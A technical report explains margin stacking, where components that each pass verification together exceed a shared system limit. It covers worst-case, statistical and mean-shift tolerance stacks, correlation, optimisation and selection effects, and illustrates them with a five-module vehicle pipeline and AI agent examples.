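# Margin stacking: how components that each pass verification can use up a system's safety margin together

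## Limits, margins and what it means to verify a component

Margin stacking can make a system fail even though each of its parts has passed its own test. Each part's specification allows it to deviate a little from its intended behaviour, and engineers check that it stays within that limit. If many parts approach their limits at the same time without exceeding them, and their deviations push in the same direction, the combined deviation can make the whole system unsafe. Mechanical engineers study this problem as tolerance stack-up, but it can occur in any system whose parts are specified and checked one at a time, including many AI systems. For example, a vehicle's software may chain a model that recognises objects to another that plans a path, and a travel assistant may split a request among several agents, which are AI programs that choose and carry out actions on their own.

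### Components, limits and tolerances

A *component* is a part of a system, of any size, that somebody specifies and verifies on its own, such as a steel washer, a software module, an AI model or an agent. An engine is one component to the truck maker that buys it and many components to the firm that builds it.

A component's specification names a quantity and limits how much it may vary. For example, the drawing for a washer might call for a thickness of 2.00 mm, give or take 0.05 mm. The intended thickness, 2.00 mm, is the *nominal value*. The allowed deviation from it, 0.05 mm, is the *tolerance*, written T. Some engineers call the full width of the band, 0.10 mm, the tolerance, but here T always means the distance from the nominal value to one edge. The smallest and largest thicknesses the drawing allows, 1.95 mm and 2.05 mm, are the *component limits*.

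Suppose ten of these washers go on a bolt that leaves 20.3 mm of room beneath its nut. This 20.3 mm is a *system limit*, a value of some system-wide quantity (here, the height of the pile) beyond which the system is unsafe or fails its requirement. The washer's drawing doesn't show this limit, and the inspector who gauges the washers doesn't need to know it.

Manufacturers have a reason not to stay well clear of their component limits. Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues (2023) note in *Margins in design*, a review of the engineering literature, that wider tolerances usually make a part cheaper to produce, though they can cause problems during assembly. They also note that tolerances that are ideal for each part individually may not give an ideal tolerance for the assembly. Engineers call the combined effect of individual deviations on one system-wide quantity the *stack-up*.

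### Margin, and the two senses of margin stacking

A *margin* is the distance between a quantity's actual or predicted value and its limit. If all ten washers are exactly nominal, the pile is 20.0 mm high and the system has a margin of 0.3 mm. A washer that measures 2.04 mm has a margin of 0.01 mm to its own upper limit, and the inspector sees only this margin, not the pile's.

Engineers leave margins because they do not know everything about a design's loads, materials and uses. In a 1900 letter, which Brahma and colleagues reproduce in their review, Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his flying machine to bear about five times his weight. Margin has no settled definition. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the review cites, defines a reactor's safety margin as the difference or ratio between the actual value of a parameter and the value at which a system or component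 fails. Brahma and colleagues prefer to define margin by capability, so a motor that must deliver 10 kW and can deliver 12 kW has a margin of 2 kW.

These differences are mostly harmless, but the starting point of the measurement matters a good deal. Under one definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the margin runs from the worst *normal* operating condition to the point of failure. A system can have a healthy margin measured from its typical behaviour and none measured from the worst behaviour its specifications permit, and most problems with margin stacking arise from the gap between the two.

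Engineers may also use "margin stacking" for the opposite fault, in which several teams each add a safety allowance without knowing what the others have added, and the design ends up needlessly heavy, slow or large. *Margins Leading to Over-Capacity* (Jones, Eckert and Gericke, 2018) describes an extreme case, the boiler house of a British hospital. The contractors for a new building asked for 12 MW of heat and insisted on it, although the hospital trust's own engineers thought the figure excessive. According to staff interviewed by the researchers, the trust then allowed another 4 MW for its older buildings and added a spare boiler. It ended up with three boilers of 8.2 MW each, or 24.6 MW in all, for a site whose demand peaks at between 5 and 6 MW in winter. The researchers found only one recorded margin in 567 project documents, an 8% uplift for heat lost in distribution, and could not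 establish where all the rest had come from.

In this report, margin stacking means that components which each stay within their limits together use up the system's margin. This is the dangerous fault, as distinct from the wasteful one, in which accumulated allowances lead to overdesign. Both arise because the people who set the individual allowances cannot see one another's, and both can occur in one organisation. In *Design margins in industrial practice*, Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues (2020) found that different groups at the truck maker Volvo had different notions of a margin and did not disclose how much they had added or why. The researchers warn that such accumulation can lead to overdesign, and also to risk where some part of the design receives too little margin.

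### Shared limits and claims

The system limit for the pile of washers is a length. Many other system limits apply to something that the components use up or add to, such as money, time, memory or risk. A limit of this kind is a *shared limit*, and the amount of it that a component uses is that component's *claim*.

Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, give an example from travel planning. A traveller asks for four days in Lisbon for at most $2,800. One component plans the itinerary, a budget planner chooses flights and a hotel, and a third component works out what to pack. Museum tickets from the itinerary and the budget planner's flights and hotel all count against the shared $2,800 limit. The packing component spends none of the money. It uses luggage space, which no other component uses directly, so it doesn't compete with the others for a shared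 resource.

Claims and tolerances describe the same quantity, but a claim is measured from zero and a tolerance from the nominal value. If a hotel normally costs $600 and can never cost more than $700, its nominal claim is $600 and its upward tolerance is $100. The arithmetic that engineers developed for metal parts therefore also works for budgets and response times.

A shared limit is awkward because the components lack a common view of its use. Dev and colleagues point out that no component in the travel system has information about what the others consume. The itinerary planner can follow all its rules, including those on opening hours and travel times, and still choose the tickets that take the trip over $2,800.

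### What verification establishes, and what it leaves out

Verifying a component means producing evidence that it meets its specification. NIST's glossary entry for *verification* uses the wording of the international quality standard ISO 9000, which requires objective evidence that a thing fulfils its "specified requirements". NASA's systems engineering guidance uses the word in the same way and applies it to any element of a system, whether engineers built, coded, bought or reused it. In both definitions the requirement comes first, and the evidence covers only what the requirement covers.

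The evidence can take several forms, and they differ in strength:

- A *proof* shows by logic that the component stays within its limit for every input that the proof's assumptions allow. A programmer might prove, for instance, that a loop can never run more than a thousand times.
- An *exhaustive check* tries every case. This works only if the cases are few enough, as with a small controller whose input is a 16-bit number and which therefore has 65,536 possible inputs.
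- A *statistical bound* rests on a sample. If a component goes through 3,000 independent random trials without once exceeding its limit, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it exceeds the limit in fewer than about one case in 1,000, provided that the trials resemble the conditions of real use.

A single system can mix different kinds of verification. In the travel assistant, the itinerary planner's schedules are feasible by construction, which is close to a proof, while the budget planner keeps the cost under its cap only with a required probability.

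Stronger evidence makes it more certain that a component meets its specification, but it is still evidence about that component alone. An inspector who has a perfect gauge and never passes a washer thicker than 2.05 mm has not shown that ten of them fit under the nut. Someone has to add up the thicknesses and compare the sum with 20.3 mm, a separate check that no washer specification includes.

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) includes a principle of "compositional trustworthiness", under which engineers may not infer that a combination of elements is trustworthy from the fact that each element is. They may not even assume that the combination is as trustworthy as its weakest element, and have to assess it as if it were a single element. NIST's reason is that a system's functions emerge from the interaction of its elements. Margin stacking can happen without complex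 interaction, as it does with the washers, which merely lie on top of one another.

In AI safety, the most ambitious proposal for verification is probably *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then supplies an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The aim is a quantitative guarantee of safety. The scheme doesn't specify how much of the world the model has to cover. If the specification includes the system limit and the world model includes all the components, a valid certificate rules out margin stacking, at least to the extent that the world model is accurate. If each component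 instead has its own world model, specification and certificate, the certificates are local in the same way as the washer inspection.

### The central point, stated formally

Suppose that a system has *n* components that share one limit, *B*. Write F₁ for the set of all behaviours that the specification of component 1 permits, F₂ for those of component 2, and so on. When component *i* behaves in a particular way, xᵢ, it makes a claim cᵢ(xᵢ) on the shared limit. Two sets of combinations then matter:

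- *Locally acceptable*: every combination (x₁, …, xₙ) in which each xᵢ belongs to Fᵢ.
- *Globally acceptable*: every locally acceptable combination for which c₁(x₁) + … + cₙ(xₙ) ≤ B.

Successful component verification shows that the system will always be in the locally acceptable set, but safety requires it to be in the globally acceptable set. Dev and colleagues describe the problem in nearly this form for any number of shared limits, and observe that the globally acceptable set is strictly smaller whenever some locally acceptable combination exceeds a limit.

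Let Lᵢ be the largest claim on the margin that the specification of component *i* permits, and let *B* be the system limit. All the components can make their largest permitted claims at once and still pass their individual checks. Passing every component check therefore guarantees that the system stays within its limit exactly when L₁ + … + Lₙ ≤ B. If the sum is more than *B*, some combinations pass every component check and still break the system limit. Better verification of the components cannot rule out these combinations, because every component in them is within its specification.

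The statement establishes that harmful combinations exist within the specifications, but not how often they would occur in a real system. It also applies only to quantities that add up. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can be safe apart and unsafe together for a different reason, which involves no total to compute. A forbidden capability may need an ability from each of them.

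### A running example: five modules and 500 milliseconds

In this invented example, a vehicle runs five AI modules in sequence. The first detects objects in the camera image, the second tracks their movement, the third predicts where they will go, the fourth plans a path, and the fifth turns the path into brake and steering commands. The vehicle must issue these commands within 500 ms of receiving the image. Each module normally takes 80 ms, and its developers have verified that it never takes more than 120 ms.

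In the vocabulary above, each module is a component with a nominal value of 80 ms and a component limit of 120 ms. The 500 ms is a shared limit, and the time a module takes is its claim. If all five modules take their typical time, the vehicle responds in 400 ms. If all five are at their limits, it responds in 600 ms, which is too late even though every module meets its specification.

The five verified limits guarantee that the whole vehicle always responds within 600 ms, but the requirement is 500 ms. The limits also don't show how often a module is slow, or whether the modules tend to be slow together. The modules' times add because they run in sequence. If all five could start at once and run in parallel, the slowest alone would set the response time, and the vehicle would never need more than 120 ms.

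## How deviations add up across components

The limits of the vehicle's five modules add up to 600 ms, which is 100 ms over its 500 ms requirement. How much this gap matters depends on how the modules' deviations combine. Mechanical engineers have three standard formulas for combining deviations, and they give different answers about whether this vehicle's design passes. Scholz (1995) reviewed the formulas and their assumptions for the aircraft maker Boeing in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*.

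### The system-wide quantity as a weighted sum

Scholz writes A for the system-wide quantity, such as the total response time, and X₁ to Xₙ for the quantities of the n components. A weighted sum connects them:

A = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

The coefficient aᵢ, the sensitivity of the whole to component i, is the amount A changes when Xᵢ changes by one unit, and a₀ is a constant. In the vehicle, every aᵢ is 1 and a₀ is 0, because the response time is the sum of the five modules' times. A coefficient can be negative. If a peg has to fit into a hole, the clearance is the hole's diameter minus the peg's, so the hole has a coefficient of 1 and the peg −1.

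A sum is a good approximation near the nominal values for many system-wide quantities that are not exact sums, as long as the deviations are small and the relationship is smooth. Each aᵢ is then the slope in the direction of Xᵢ. Scholz gives the distance between a drilled hole's centre and its intended position as an exception. That distance is √(X₁² + X₂²), where X₁ and X₂ are the errors in the two directions, and its graph has a sharp point at zero, so it has no slope there. Scholz says such cases occur in practice but get little attention in the literature.

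### The worst-case stack

Suppose that every component sits at whichever edge of its tolerance pushes A upwards. This is the upper edge if aᵢ is positive and the lower edge if it is negative. Component i then adds |aᵢ|Tᵢ to the total deviation, where Tᵢ is its tolerance and the bars mean that the sign of aᵢ is ignored. The sum is the worst-case stack:

T(worst) = |a₁|T₁ + |a₂|T₂ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ

Each of the vehicle's five modules has a tolerance of 40 ms, so modules that all pass verification can together add at most 5 × 40 = 200 ms to the nominal 400 ms. In the worst case, the total is 600 ms, and the design fails.

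When the worst-case stack fits within the system's requirement, every assembly of acceptable parts will fit "with mathematical certainty", as Scholz puts it. The formula involves no probabilities, so it doesn't matter how the deviations arise or whether they have a common cause. The guarantee holds only if every part is within its tolerance, which in a factory means gauging all of them.

### The statistical stack

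The statistical stack accounts for the fact that deviations can partly cancel, as when one module is slow and the next is fast. Five independent modules will rarely all be slow at once.

To derive it, treat each Xᵢ as a random quantity whose average is the nominal value. Its standard deviation, σᵢ, measures how widely its values scatter around that average, and the square of the standard deviation is its variance. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of A is a₁²σ₁² + … + aₙ²σₙ². The next step is to connect σᵢ with the tolerance. Engineers usually suppose that the values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the tolerance is three standard deviations wide on each side, so that σᵢ = Tᵢ/3. On a bell curve 99.73% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average. Applying the same convention to A gives its tolerance as three times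 its own standard deviation, and the threes cancel:

T(stat) = √(a₁²T₁² + a₂²T₂² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

Engineers often call this the root-sum-square (RSS) method. Scholz explains the difference between the two stacks with Pythagoras's theorem. In a box with sides of length |aᵢ|Tᵢ, the worst-case stack is the distance between opposite corners along the edges, and the statistical stack is the shorter distance along the diagonal.

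For the vehicle, the statistical stack is √(5 × 40²), or 89 ms. The predicted response time is 489 ms, and the design passes.

The system passes, but it will still sometimes respond late. Under these assumptions, the total response time has a standard deviation of about 30 ms, and roughly one response in 2,500 takes longer than 500 ms. If the vehicle processes ten images a second, it will issue a late command about once every four minutes. That rate might be acceptable in a product whose failures do little harm, but probably not in a vehicle.

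### The mean-shift stack

Real components often have an average that differs from the nominal value. Scholz therefore splits each component's value into three parts:

Xᵢ = νᵢ + Δᵢ + εᵢ

Here νᵢ is the nominal value, Δᵢ is the mean shift (a constant offset), and εᵢ is the random variation around the shifted mean. Only the random variation can be expected to cancel.

Let η (eta) be the largest mean shift that the engineers allow for, as a fraction of the tolerance, so that a component's average may be off by as much as ηTᵢ. The component still has to stay within its limits, which leaves (1 − η)Tᵢ of room for random variation on the side towards which the average has moved. Now add the shifts as in the worst case, since they may all go the same way, and combine the random parts statistically:

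T(shift) = η × T(worst) + (1 − η) × T(stat)

Mansoor proposed this combination in 1963. Greenwood and Chase developed it further in 1987 and presented it as a unified method, because η = 0 gives the statistical stack and η = 1 gives the worst case.

With η = 0.25, the vehicle's mean-shift stack is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 89, or 117 ms. This brings the response time to 517 ms, so the design fails. Each module now averages 90 ms instead of the 80 ms its developers intended, and varies between about 60 and 120 ms. No module has broken its limit, but the average response takes 450 ms and about one in 80 responses is late, compared with one in 2,500 before. Even a shift of less than 4 ms per module, with η just under 0.1, is enough to use up the 11 ms of margin that the statistical stack left and bring the response time to 500 ms.

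A shift of a quarter of the tolerance is a reasonable allowance. *Information Models for Design Tolerancing* (Sudarsan, Roy and colleagues, 2000) discusses the convention behind Motorola's Six Sigma quality programme, which allows for a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. When the limits are six standard deviations from the nominal value, that shift is a quarter of the tolerance. It leaves 4.5 standard deviations between the shifted mean and the nearer limit, and the programme's figure of 3.4 defects per million is the share of a bell curve that lies beyond that limit.

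In the MIT lecture notes *Variation in Assemblies*, Whitney (2004) works through a smaller case. Three parts each have a tolerance of 0.0173, so their statistical stack is 0.030. If the average of each part is off by 0.00167, about a tenth of its tolerance, the three shifts add up to 0.005. The upper limit is then 2.5 standard deviations from the assembly's average instead of three. Whitney puts the share of assemblies outside the limits at 1.24%, which counts both ends of the bell curve. The share beyond the upper limit alone is about 0.6%, more than four times what it would be without the shift.

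### Growth with the number of components

If all n components have the same tolerance T and a sensitivity of 1, the worst-case stack is nT and the statistical stack is √n × T. The mean-shift stack is

T(shift) = ηnT + (1 − η)√n × T

The first term is proportional to n, so it eventually outgrows the second, however small η is. Any fixed mean shift therefore makes the stack grow in proportion to n again. The two terms are equal at nine components when η = 0.25, and at 81 when η = 0.1. Designers may thus learn little from a chain of three or four parts about how a chain of thirty will behave.

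The table gives each stack as a multiple of T. The last column belongs to a variant in which the shifts themselves are random.

| Components | Worst case | Statistical | Mean shift, η = 0.25 | Random mean shifts, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 32.5 | 14.3 |

The variant answers a reasonable objection to the mean-shift stack, which is that the shifts need not all go in the harmful direction. If manufacturers are just failing to hit the nominal value exactly, some will miss high and others low. In the 1963 discussion of Mansoor's paper, Desmond suggested stacking the shifts statistically too, which Mansoor had already considered and rejected as too optimistic. Scholz later found that Desmond's formula wrongly reduced each component's random variation as if its shift were always the largest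 allowed, although most random shifts are smaller and leave room for more variation. When all components have the same η, the formula gives the same result as the plain statistical stack, as if there were no shifts.

Scholz's corrected version multiplies the statistical stack by 1 + 1.73η, assuming the shifts are equally likely to fall anywhere in their allowed range and the remaining variation follows a bell curve. This factor doesn't depend on n, so the stack again grows with the square root of n. Because the formula is deliberately cautious, it gives a larger result than the ordinary mean-shift stack for a chain of only five components.

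Scholz points out that random variation is new in each assembly, while random shifts are drawn once and then stay the same. If the shifts happen to combine badly, a large proportion of assemblies may fail until somebody corrects the averages. A favourable formula for random shifts describes most of the designs that a firm might end up with, but not the ones with bad shifts.

### Premises of the statistical method

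Scholz reports that results in practice were usually "not quite as good as advertised", and that assemblies failed more often than the statistical stack predicted. The review gives no failure rates, so the size of the discrepancy is unclear. Wevolver's *Tolerance stack up analysis worst case vs RSS methods* (2026), a trade article, still describes the method as optimistic because its assumptions of randomness, a bell-shaped distribution, correct centring and independence are often violated.

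To count as random, the values must vary and also come from a stable process, so that a sample from last month is a guide to next month. Scholz notes that manufacturers demonstrate this by measuring samples, and that a record of which parts passed a gauge is much less useful because it doesn't show where in the tolerance they lay. A similar problem would arise with the vehicle, because a certificate that a module never exceeds 120 ms doesn't give its average or spread, and the statistical stack requires both.

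The shape of the distribution matters because the formula equates the tolerance with three standard deviations. Suppose that a module's time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 120 ms, which is known as a uniform distribution. Its standard deviation is then T/√3, or 23 ms, where the bell curve had 13 ms. Three standard deviations come to 1.732 × T, so engineers multiply the statistical stack by an *inflation factor* of 1.732. Scholz collects such factors for several shapes. Applied to the vehicle, they give these results:

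| Distribution within the tolerance | Inflation factor | Predicted response time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1 | 489 ms |
| Triangular | 1.225 | 510 ms |
| Elliptical | 1.5 | 534 ms |
| Uniform | 1.732 | 555 ms |
| U-shaped, with most values near the edges | 2.023 | 581 ms |

The system passes only if the components' deviations follow bell curves. With uniform distributions, 2.5% of responses would be late even with perfect centring and full independence, more than sixty times as many as with bell curves. Adding many components makes the total more bell-shaped (the central limit theorem), but it doesn't reduce the larger standard deviations of the uniform distributions. The approximation is also least reliable at the far ends of the curve. Scholz warns that a calculated 99.73% might really be only 98%.

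Designers often have to assume the shape of a distribution before they have any data. Diet, Couellan and colleagues (2020), in *A statistical approach for tolerancing from design stage to measurements analysis*, explain that aircraft makers don't build a trial series, so engineers at Airbus can't check during design whether dimensions will follow a bell curve. The engineers use a rule that approximates the sum of uniform distributions. For three parts with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3, the worst-case stack is 6, the statistical stack is 3.7, and the Airbus rule gives 5.6. With so few parts, the cautious assumption about shape cancels most of the reduction from the statistical method. For the vehicle's five equal tolerances, the rule gives 149 ms, which makes the response time 549 ms.

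Bender, an early critic of the plain statistical method, proposed an inflation factor of 1.5 in 1962. According to Scholz, this was mainly because production operators, when asked what tolerance they can hold, usually name about two thirds of the true spread, a range that covers roughly 95% of the pieces. Multiplying by 3/2 corrects for this. In *Statistical Tolerancing as it Relates to Quality Control and the Designer* (1968), Bender complained of "some unrealistic assumptions" in the probability method and offered a method with results between the two extremes. Gilson had suggested a factor of 1.6 in 1951, with a formula that Scholz calls empirical and finds poorly justified.

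Engineers have used the same inflation factors to compensate for off-centre processes, a practice Greenwood and Chase compared to a Band-Aid. An inflation factor enlarges the stack by a fixed proportion, so the stack still grows with √n, while a persistent shift grows with n. For a shift of a quarter of the tolerance, Bender's factor of 1.5 is enough for up to nine equal components but too small for more. Scholz partly defends the practice. If operators keep readjusting an off-centre process and keep missing the centre, the shift turns into extra variation, which is what an inflation factor represents.

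A system can be off-centre even when its components are well centred. Diet and colleagues compare the measured average of a whole assembly with the average predicted from its measured parts. In their worked example the two differ by 0.6, on an assembly with a target tolerance of 5.6. Such offsets can be found only by measuring the whole assembly. Diet and colleagues attribute them to effects such as gravity during assembly, measurement errors or unmeasured parts.

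### Correlation between components

Scholz calls independence probably the most essential cornerstone of the statistical method. Random deviations don't cancel if they tend to go in the same direction at the same time, as the sizes of metal parts do when the parts warm up together.

The *correlation coefficient*, ρ (rho), measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent components and 1 for components whose deviations move in lockstep. Take n components that each have a sensitivity of 1 and a standard deviation σ, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their total contains one term σ² for each component. It also contains one term ρσ² for each ordered pair of different components, of which there are n(n − 1). Altogether:

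variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the total is √n × σ, as in the ordinary statistical stack. If ρ = 1, it is nσ, and three standard deviations equal nT, the worst-case stack. With partial correlation, the standard deviation is close to √ρ × nσ for large n, so it also grows roughly in proportion to n, but more slowly than with full correlation.

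Because of the square root, even weak correlations can add a surprising amount to the stack. For the vehicle, the stack is 89 ms multiplied by √(1 + 4ρ), which reaches the available 100 ms when ρ is only 0.0625. Most people would see no pattern in a scatter plot of two modules' times with a correlation that low. In a long chain, the same correlation adds as much as a persistent shift of a quarter of the tolerance, since √0.0625 is 0.25. The vehicle's predicted response time is 533 ms at ρ = 0.3 and 600 ms at ρ = 1.

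Correlation has a still larger effect on the chance that several parts reach their limits at once. Kumar (2005), in *Lecture # 26*, from a university course on quality engineering, considers three parts with limits four standard deviations from the nominal value. The chance that one part lies at or beyond its lower limit is about 0.00003, or one in 33,000. For all three at once, Kumar multiplies the chances and gets 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 37 trillion. The multiplication is valid only if the parts are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance for all three would still be about one in 33,000, roughly a billion times higher than Kumar's result.

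Whether correlation does harm depends on the signs of the sensitivities. If a peg and its hole both expand by the same amount, the clearance doesn't change. Manufacturers sometimes create a helpful correlation on purpose. Whitney describes workers measuring each shaft and, if it is a little large, fitting it into a bearing that is also a little large. In the vehicle, all the sensitivities are positive, so a slow module can be offset only by a fast one, and any positive correlation makes such an offset less likely.

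### Why quantiles do not add

Software engineers often specify response times by a *quantile*. A module's 90% quantile is the time within which it responds in 90% of cases. The sum of the five modules' 90% quantiles is generally not the 90% quantile of the vehicle's response time, and it can be too high or too low.

If the modules are independent and follow the bell curve used above, each has a 90% quantile of 97 ms, and the five add up to 485 ms. The total's own 90% quantile is only 438 ms, because faster modules can offset one or two slow ones. The vehicle stays under 485 ms about 99.8% of the time, so adding the quantiles is much too pessimistic here.

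Now suppose that each module takes 80 ms in 92% of cases and 120 ms in the remaining 8%, again independently. Each module's 90% quantile is 80 ms, and the five add up to 400 ms. But the chance that none of the five is slow is 0.92⁵, or 66%, so about a third of all responses take longer than 400 ms. The 90% quantile of the total is 440 ms. Adding the modules' quantiles underestimates it here because each module is slow in less than 10% of cases, so its own 90% quantile doesn't reflect them.

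The quantiles do add if the modules' delays always rise and fall together. In the second example, all five modules would then be slow in the same 8% of cases, and the total's 90% quantile would be exactly 400 ms. This would not make the passengers safer, because those 8% of responses would take 600 ms, whereas with independent modules fewer than 0.5% would take more than 500 ms. A 90% quantile doesn't show how slow the worst tenth of cases are, and those cases are usually the ones that matter for a safety limit.

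Whatever the correlation, if each of n components exceeds its own value with probability at most p, the total exceeds the sum of those values with probability at most np, because the total can't be over unless at least one component is. For five 90% quantiles, this guarantees only that the total stays within the sum with a probability of at least 50%. To guarantee 90% for the whole vehicle, the engineers would have to add the modules' 98% quantiles.

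A more precise answer requires knowing how the components vary together. One method Sudarsan and colleagues describe is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for all the components and calculates the system-wide quantity each time. The draws must reproduce any correlation between the components, or the simulation will contain the same mistake as the formula.

### Certainty and its price

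The worst-case stack relies on few assumptions, but Sudarsan and colleagues write that it leads to unnecessarily tight tolerances and hence to high production costs. To pass it, the vehicle's developers would have to halve each module's tolerance to 20 ms. Longer chains require even tighter tolerances, because the stack grows with n and the system limit usually doesn't.

Statistical stacking allows looser tolerances, which make parts cheaper. The *Dimensioning and Tolerancing Handbook* says that in exchange the designer gives up the "lofty goal" that any set of acceptable parts will fit together, and accepts a small percentage of failures from the outset. Manufacturers can also save on inspection by measuring samples instead of gauging every part, although Scholz notes that each measurement costs more than a simple gauge check.

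This trade-off works well for much of manufacturing. Whitney observes that a bad combination of parts is unlikely and usually easy to recover from, particularly if there is a big bin of parts to choose from. A worker who finds that a shaft doesn't fit can take another. In the vehicle, nobody can swap a slow module for a faster one and try again once a braking command is late, so the case for the statistical stack has to rest on its failure rate alone. The estimate of that rate is only as reliable as the evidence that the modules' delays are centred and independent, and checking that each module stays below 120 ms doesn't establish either.

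Defenders of the statistical method can fairly reply that designing for the worst case spends money on a coincidence that almost never happens. Scholz writes that the worst case "usually occurs only when it is realized deliberately". The arithmetic supports this when a worker takes parts at random from separate, well-centred batches. Five modules with independent, bell-shaped times would all take more than 115 ms on the same image less than once in 500 billion images.

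## Why components reach their limits at the same time

The figure of one in 500 billion holds only if the modules are independent and well centred, and real components are often neither. Developers tune them for performance, managers pick them from several candidates, one outside event disturbs all of them, and customers pay for any part that passes inspection. Each of these can bring several components close to their limits at the same time, even if nobody intends to build the worst case.

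### Optimisation and active constraints

A component's limit constrains what its designers may choose. Hazelrigg and Stolfi (2021) point out in *The Cost on System Performance of Requirements on Differentiable Variables* that a requirement such as a maximum weight of 100 pounds rules out designs the customer will not accept but doesn't rank the remaining designs, so it gives no reason to prefer a 70-pound design to an 80-pound one. If extra weight makes the product cheaper, the designers will keep adding it until they reach 100 pounds.

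A constraint is *inactive* if the best design would have met it anyway, and *active* if it forces the designers to settle for something worse. In symbols, let x be a component's claim on a shared limit, L its component limit and f(x) the benefit its designers get. If f rises smoothly to a single peak, the best permitted x satisfies two conditions, for some number λ (lambda) that is zero or positive:

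f′(x) = λ

λ × (L − x) = 0

Here f′(x) is the benefit of one more unit of x, so λ measures what the designers would gain if the limit were one unit higher. The second condition, *complementary slackness*, requires a product to be zero, so at least one of its factors must be zero. Either x equals L and the component has no margin left, or λ is zero and a higher limit would bring no benefit. If margin remains and more x would help, the designers have not finished optimising.

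Hazelrigg and Stolfi work through the design of a table that has an oak top and steel legs and may weigh at most 50 pounds. Machining material away costs more the lighter the parts get, so the cheapest permitted table weighs exactly 50 pounds, with 30.2 for the top and 19.8 for the legs. By their cost formulas, allowing one more pound would save about $1.34. They show that if a system is at its limit and the designers have divided that limit among the components in the best way, every component is at its own limit too, so this is normal in a well-optimised system of this kind.

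The table is safe because its two component limits add up to exactly 50 pounds. Suppose instead that two generators feed a cable that can carry 100 kW, and each has passed verification for any output up to 60 kW. Their owners earn more by delivering more power, so both choose 60 kW, and the cable has to carry 120 kW. Since chance plays no part in their choice, this worst case happens every day rather than once in a billion.

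The same can happen to the vehicle. Path-planning programs often find a rough path quickly and improve it for as long as they have time. If the planner's developers care only about the quality of the path, they will let the planner run for the full 120 ms on every image. The average response then takes 440 ms, and about 1.2% of responses are late, thirty times as many as before. The table shows what happens if the developers of other modules also use their full time limits, while the running times of the remaining modules still follow independent bell curves.

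| Modules that always use 120 ms | Average response | Responses later than 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 ms | 0.04% |
| 1 | 440 ms | 1.2% |
| 2 | 480 ms | 19% |
| 3 | 520 ms | 86% |
| 4 | 560 ms | nearly all |
| 5 | 600 ms | all |

Components can overload a system even when none of them reaches its own limit. Many objectives peak inside the limit, where the constraint doesn't bind. If each generator's fuel costs rise steeply and its profit is highest at 45 kW, the cable safely carries 90 kW. If profit peaks at 55 kW, neither generator reaches its limit of 60 kW, but the cable has to carry 110 kW, which is above its limit of 100 kW. The cable is safe only if the peak is at 50 kW or below, and a fall in the price of fuel could move the peak above that.

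The planner's developers could likewise make it stop once another millisecond of planning would improve the path too little to justify the delay. To do that, they would need to know how much a millisecond of delay affects the whole vehicle, which depends on the other four modules. How often real objectives peak well inside their limits is an empirical question. In experiments with AI agents, the plans have tended to cluster just inside their limits.

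### Selection and the optimiser's curse

Developers usually test several versions of a component and keep the one with the best results. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because measurement error made it look better than it is.

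The online article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so somebody who picks the best-looking option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.04.

Suppose that each of the vehicle's five teams tests 30 versions of its module. Every version has a true average of 80 ms, but the teams measure each average with an error whose standard deviation is 5 ms. The version that looks fastest will seem to average just under 70 ms. An engineer who adds up the five winning results predicts a response time of 349 ms, but the vehicle takes 400 ms. The teams' measurement errors are independent, but because each team chose the version that looked fastest, the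 errors in the winning results have the same sign and add up like a mean shift instead of cancelling.

If the engineer uses the 51 ms that don't exist on a slower camera with a sharper image, the average response takes 451 ms instead of the expected 400 ms, and about 5% of responses are late.

A proof that a module never takes more than 120 ms involves no measurement error, so selection can't distort the worst-case stack. The statistical stack is more vulnerable to selection because its averages come from measurements. Selection can do further harm if the limit itself is established by a test. More capable versions tend to take longer, so a team that keeps the most capable version that passes a timing test will favour versions close to 120 ms. Some of those will actually exceed the limit and have passed by luck.

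This matters less when the candidates differ more. In Smith and Winkler's simulations, the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. An error in the simulation program made some of their published figures wrong, but the new figures in their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* show the same pattern. If one version of a module is 40 ms faster than all the others, measurement errors of 5 ms will hardly ever change which one is chosen.

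Smith and Winkler also propose correcting each estimate by combining it with what was known beforehand about options of that kind (a Bayesian correction). If the versions' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 ms, the same as the measurement error, then on average only half of any apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of 30 versions will seem 14 ms faster than a typical one but will be only about 7 ms faster. A simpler remedy is to test the winner again and ignore its first result. A buyer of a finished module can retest it, but can't apply the Bayesian correction unless the supplier reveals how the rejected versions performed.

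### Common causes and the loss of diversity

Components that nobody has tuned or selected can still reach their limits together if the same condition affects all of them. A crowded junction slows all four of the vehicle's modules on the same image, because the detector has more objects to find, the tracker has more to follow, and the predictor and planner have more to take into account.

Scholz doubts that parts are independent when they come from the same manufacturing process. Two agents that run the same AI model can be much less independent than two shafts from one lathe, because the agents are copies. An input that makes one slow or wasteful will tend to do the same to the other. By the correlation formula, even a weak tendency is enough to use up the vehicle's statistical margin.

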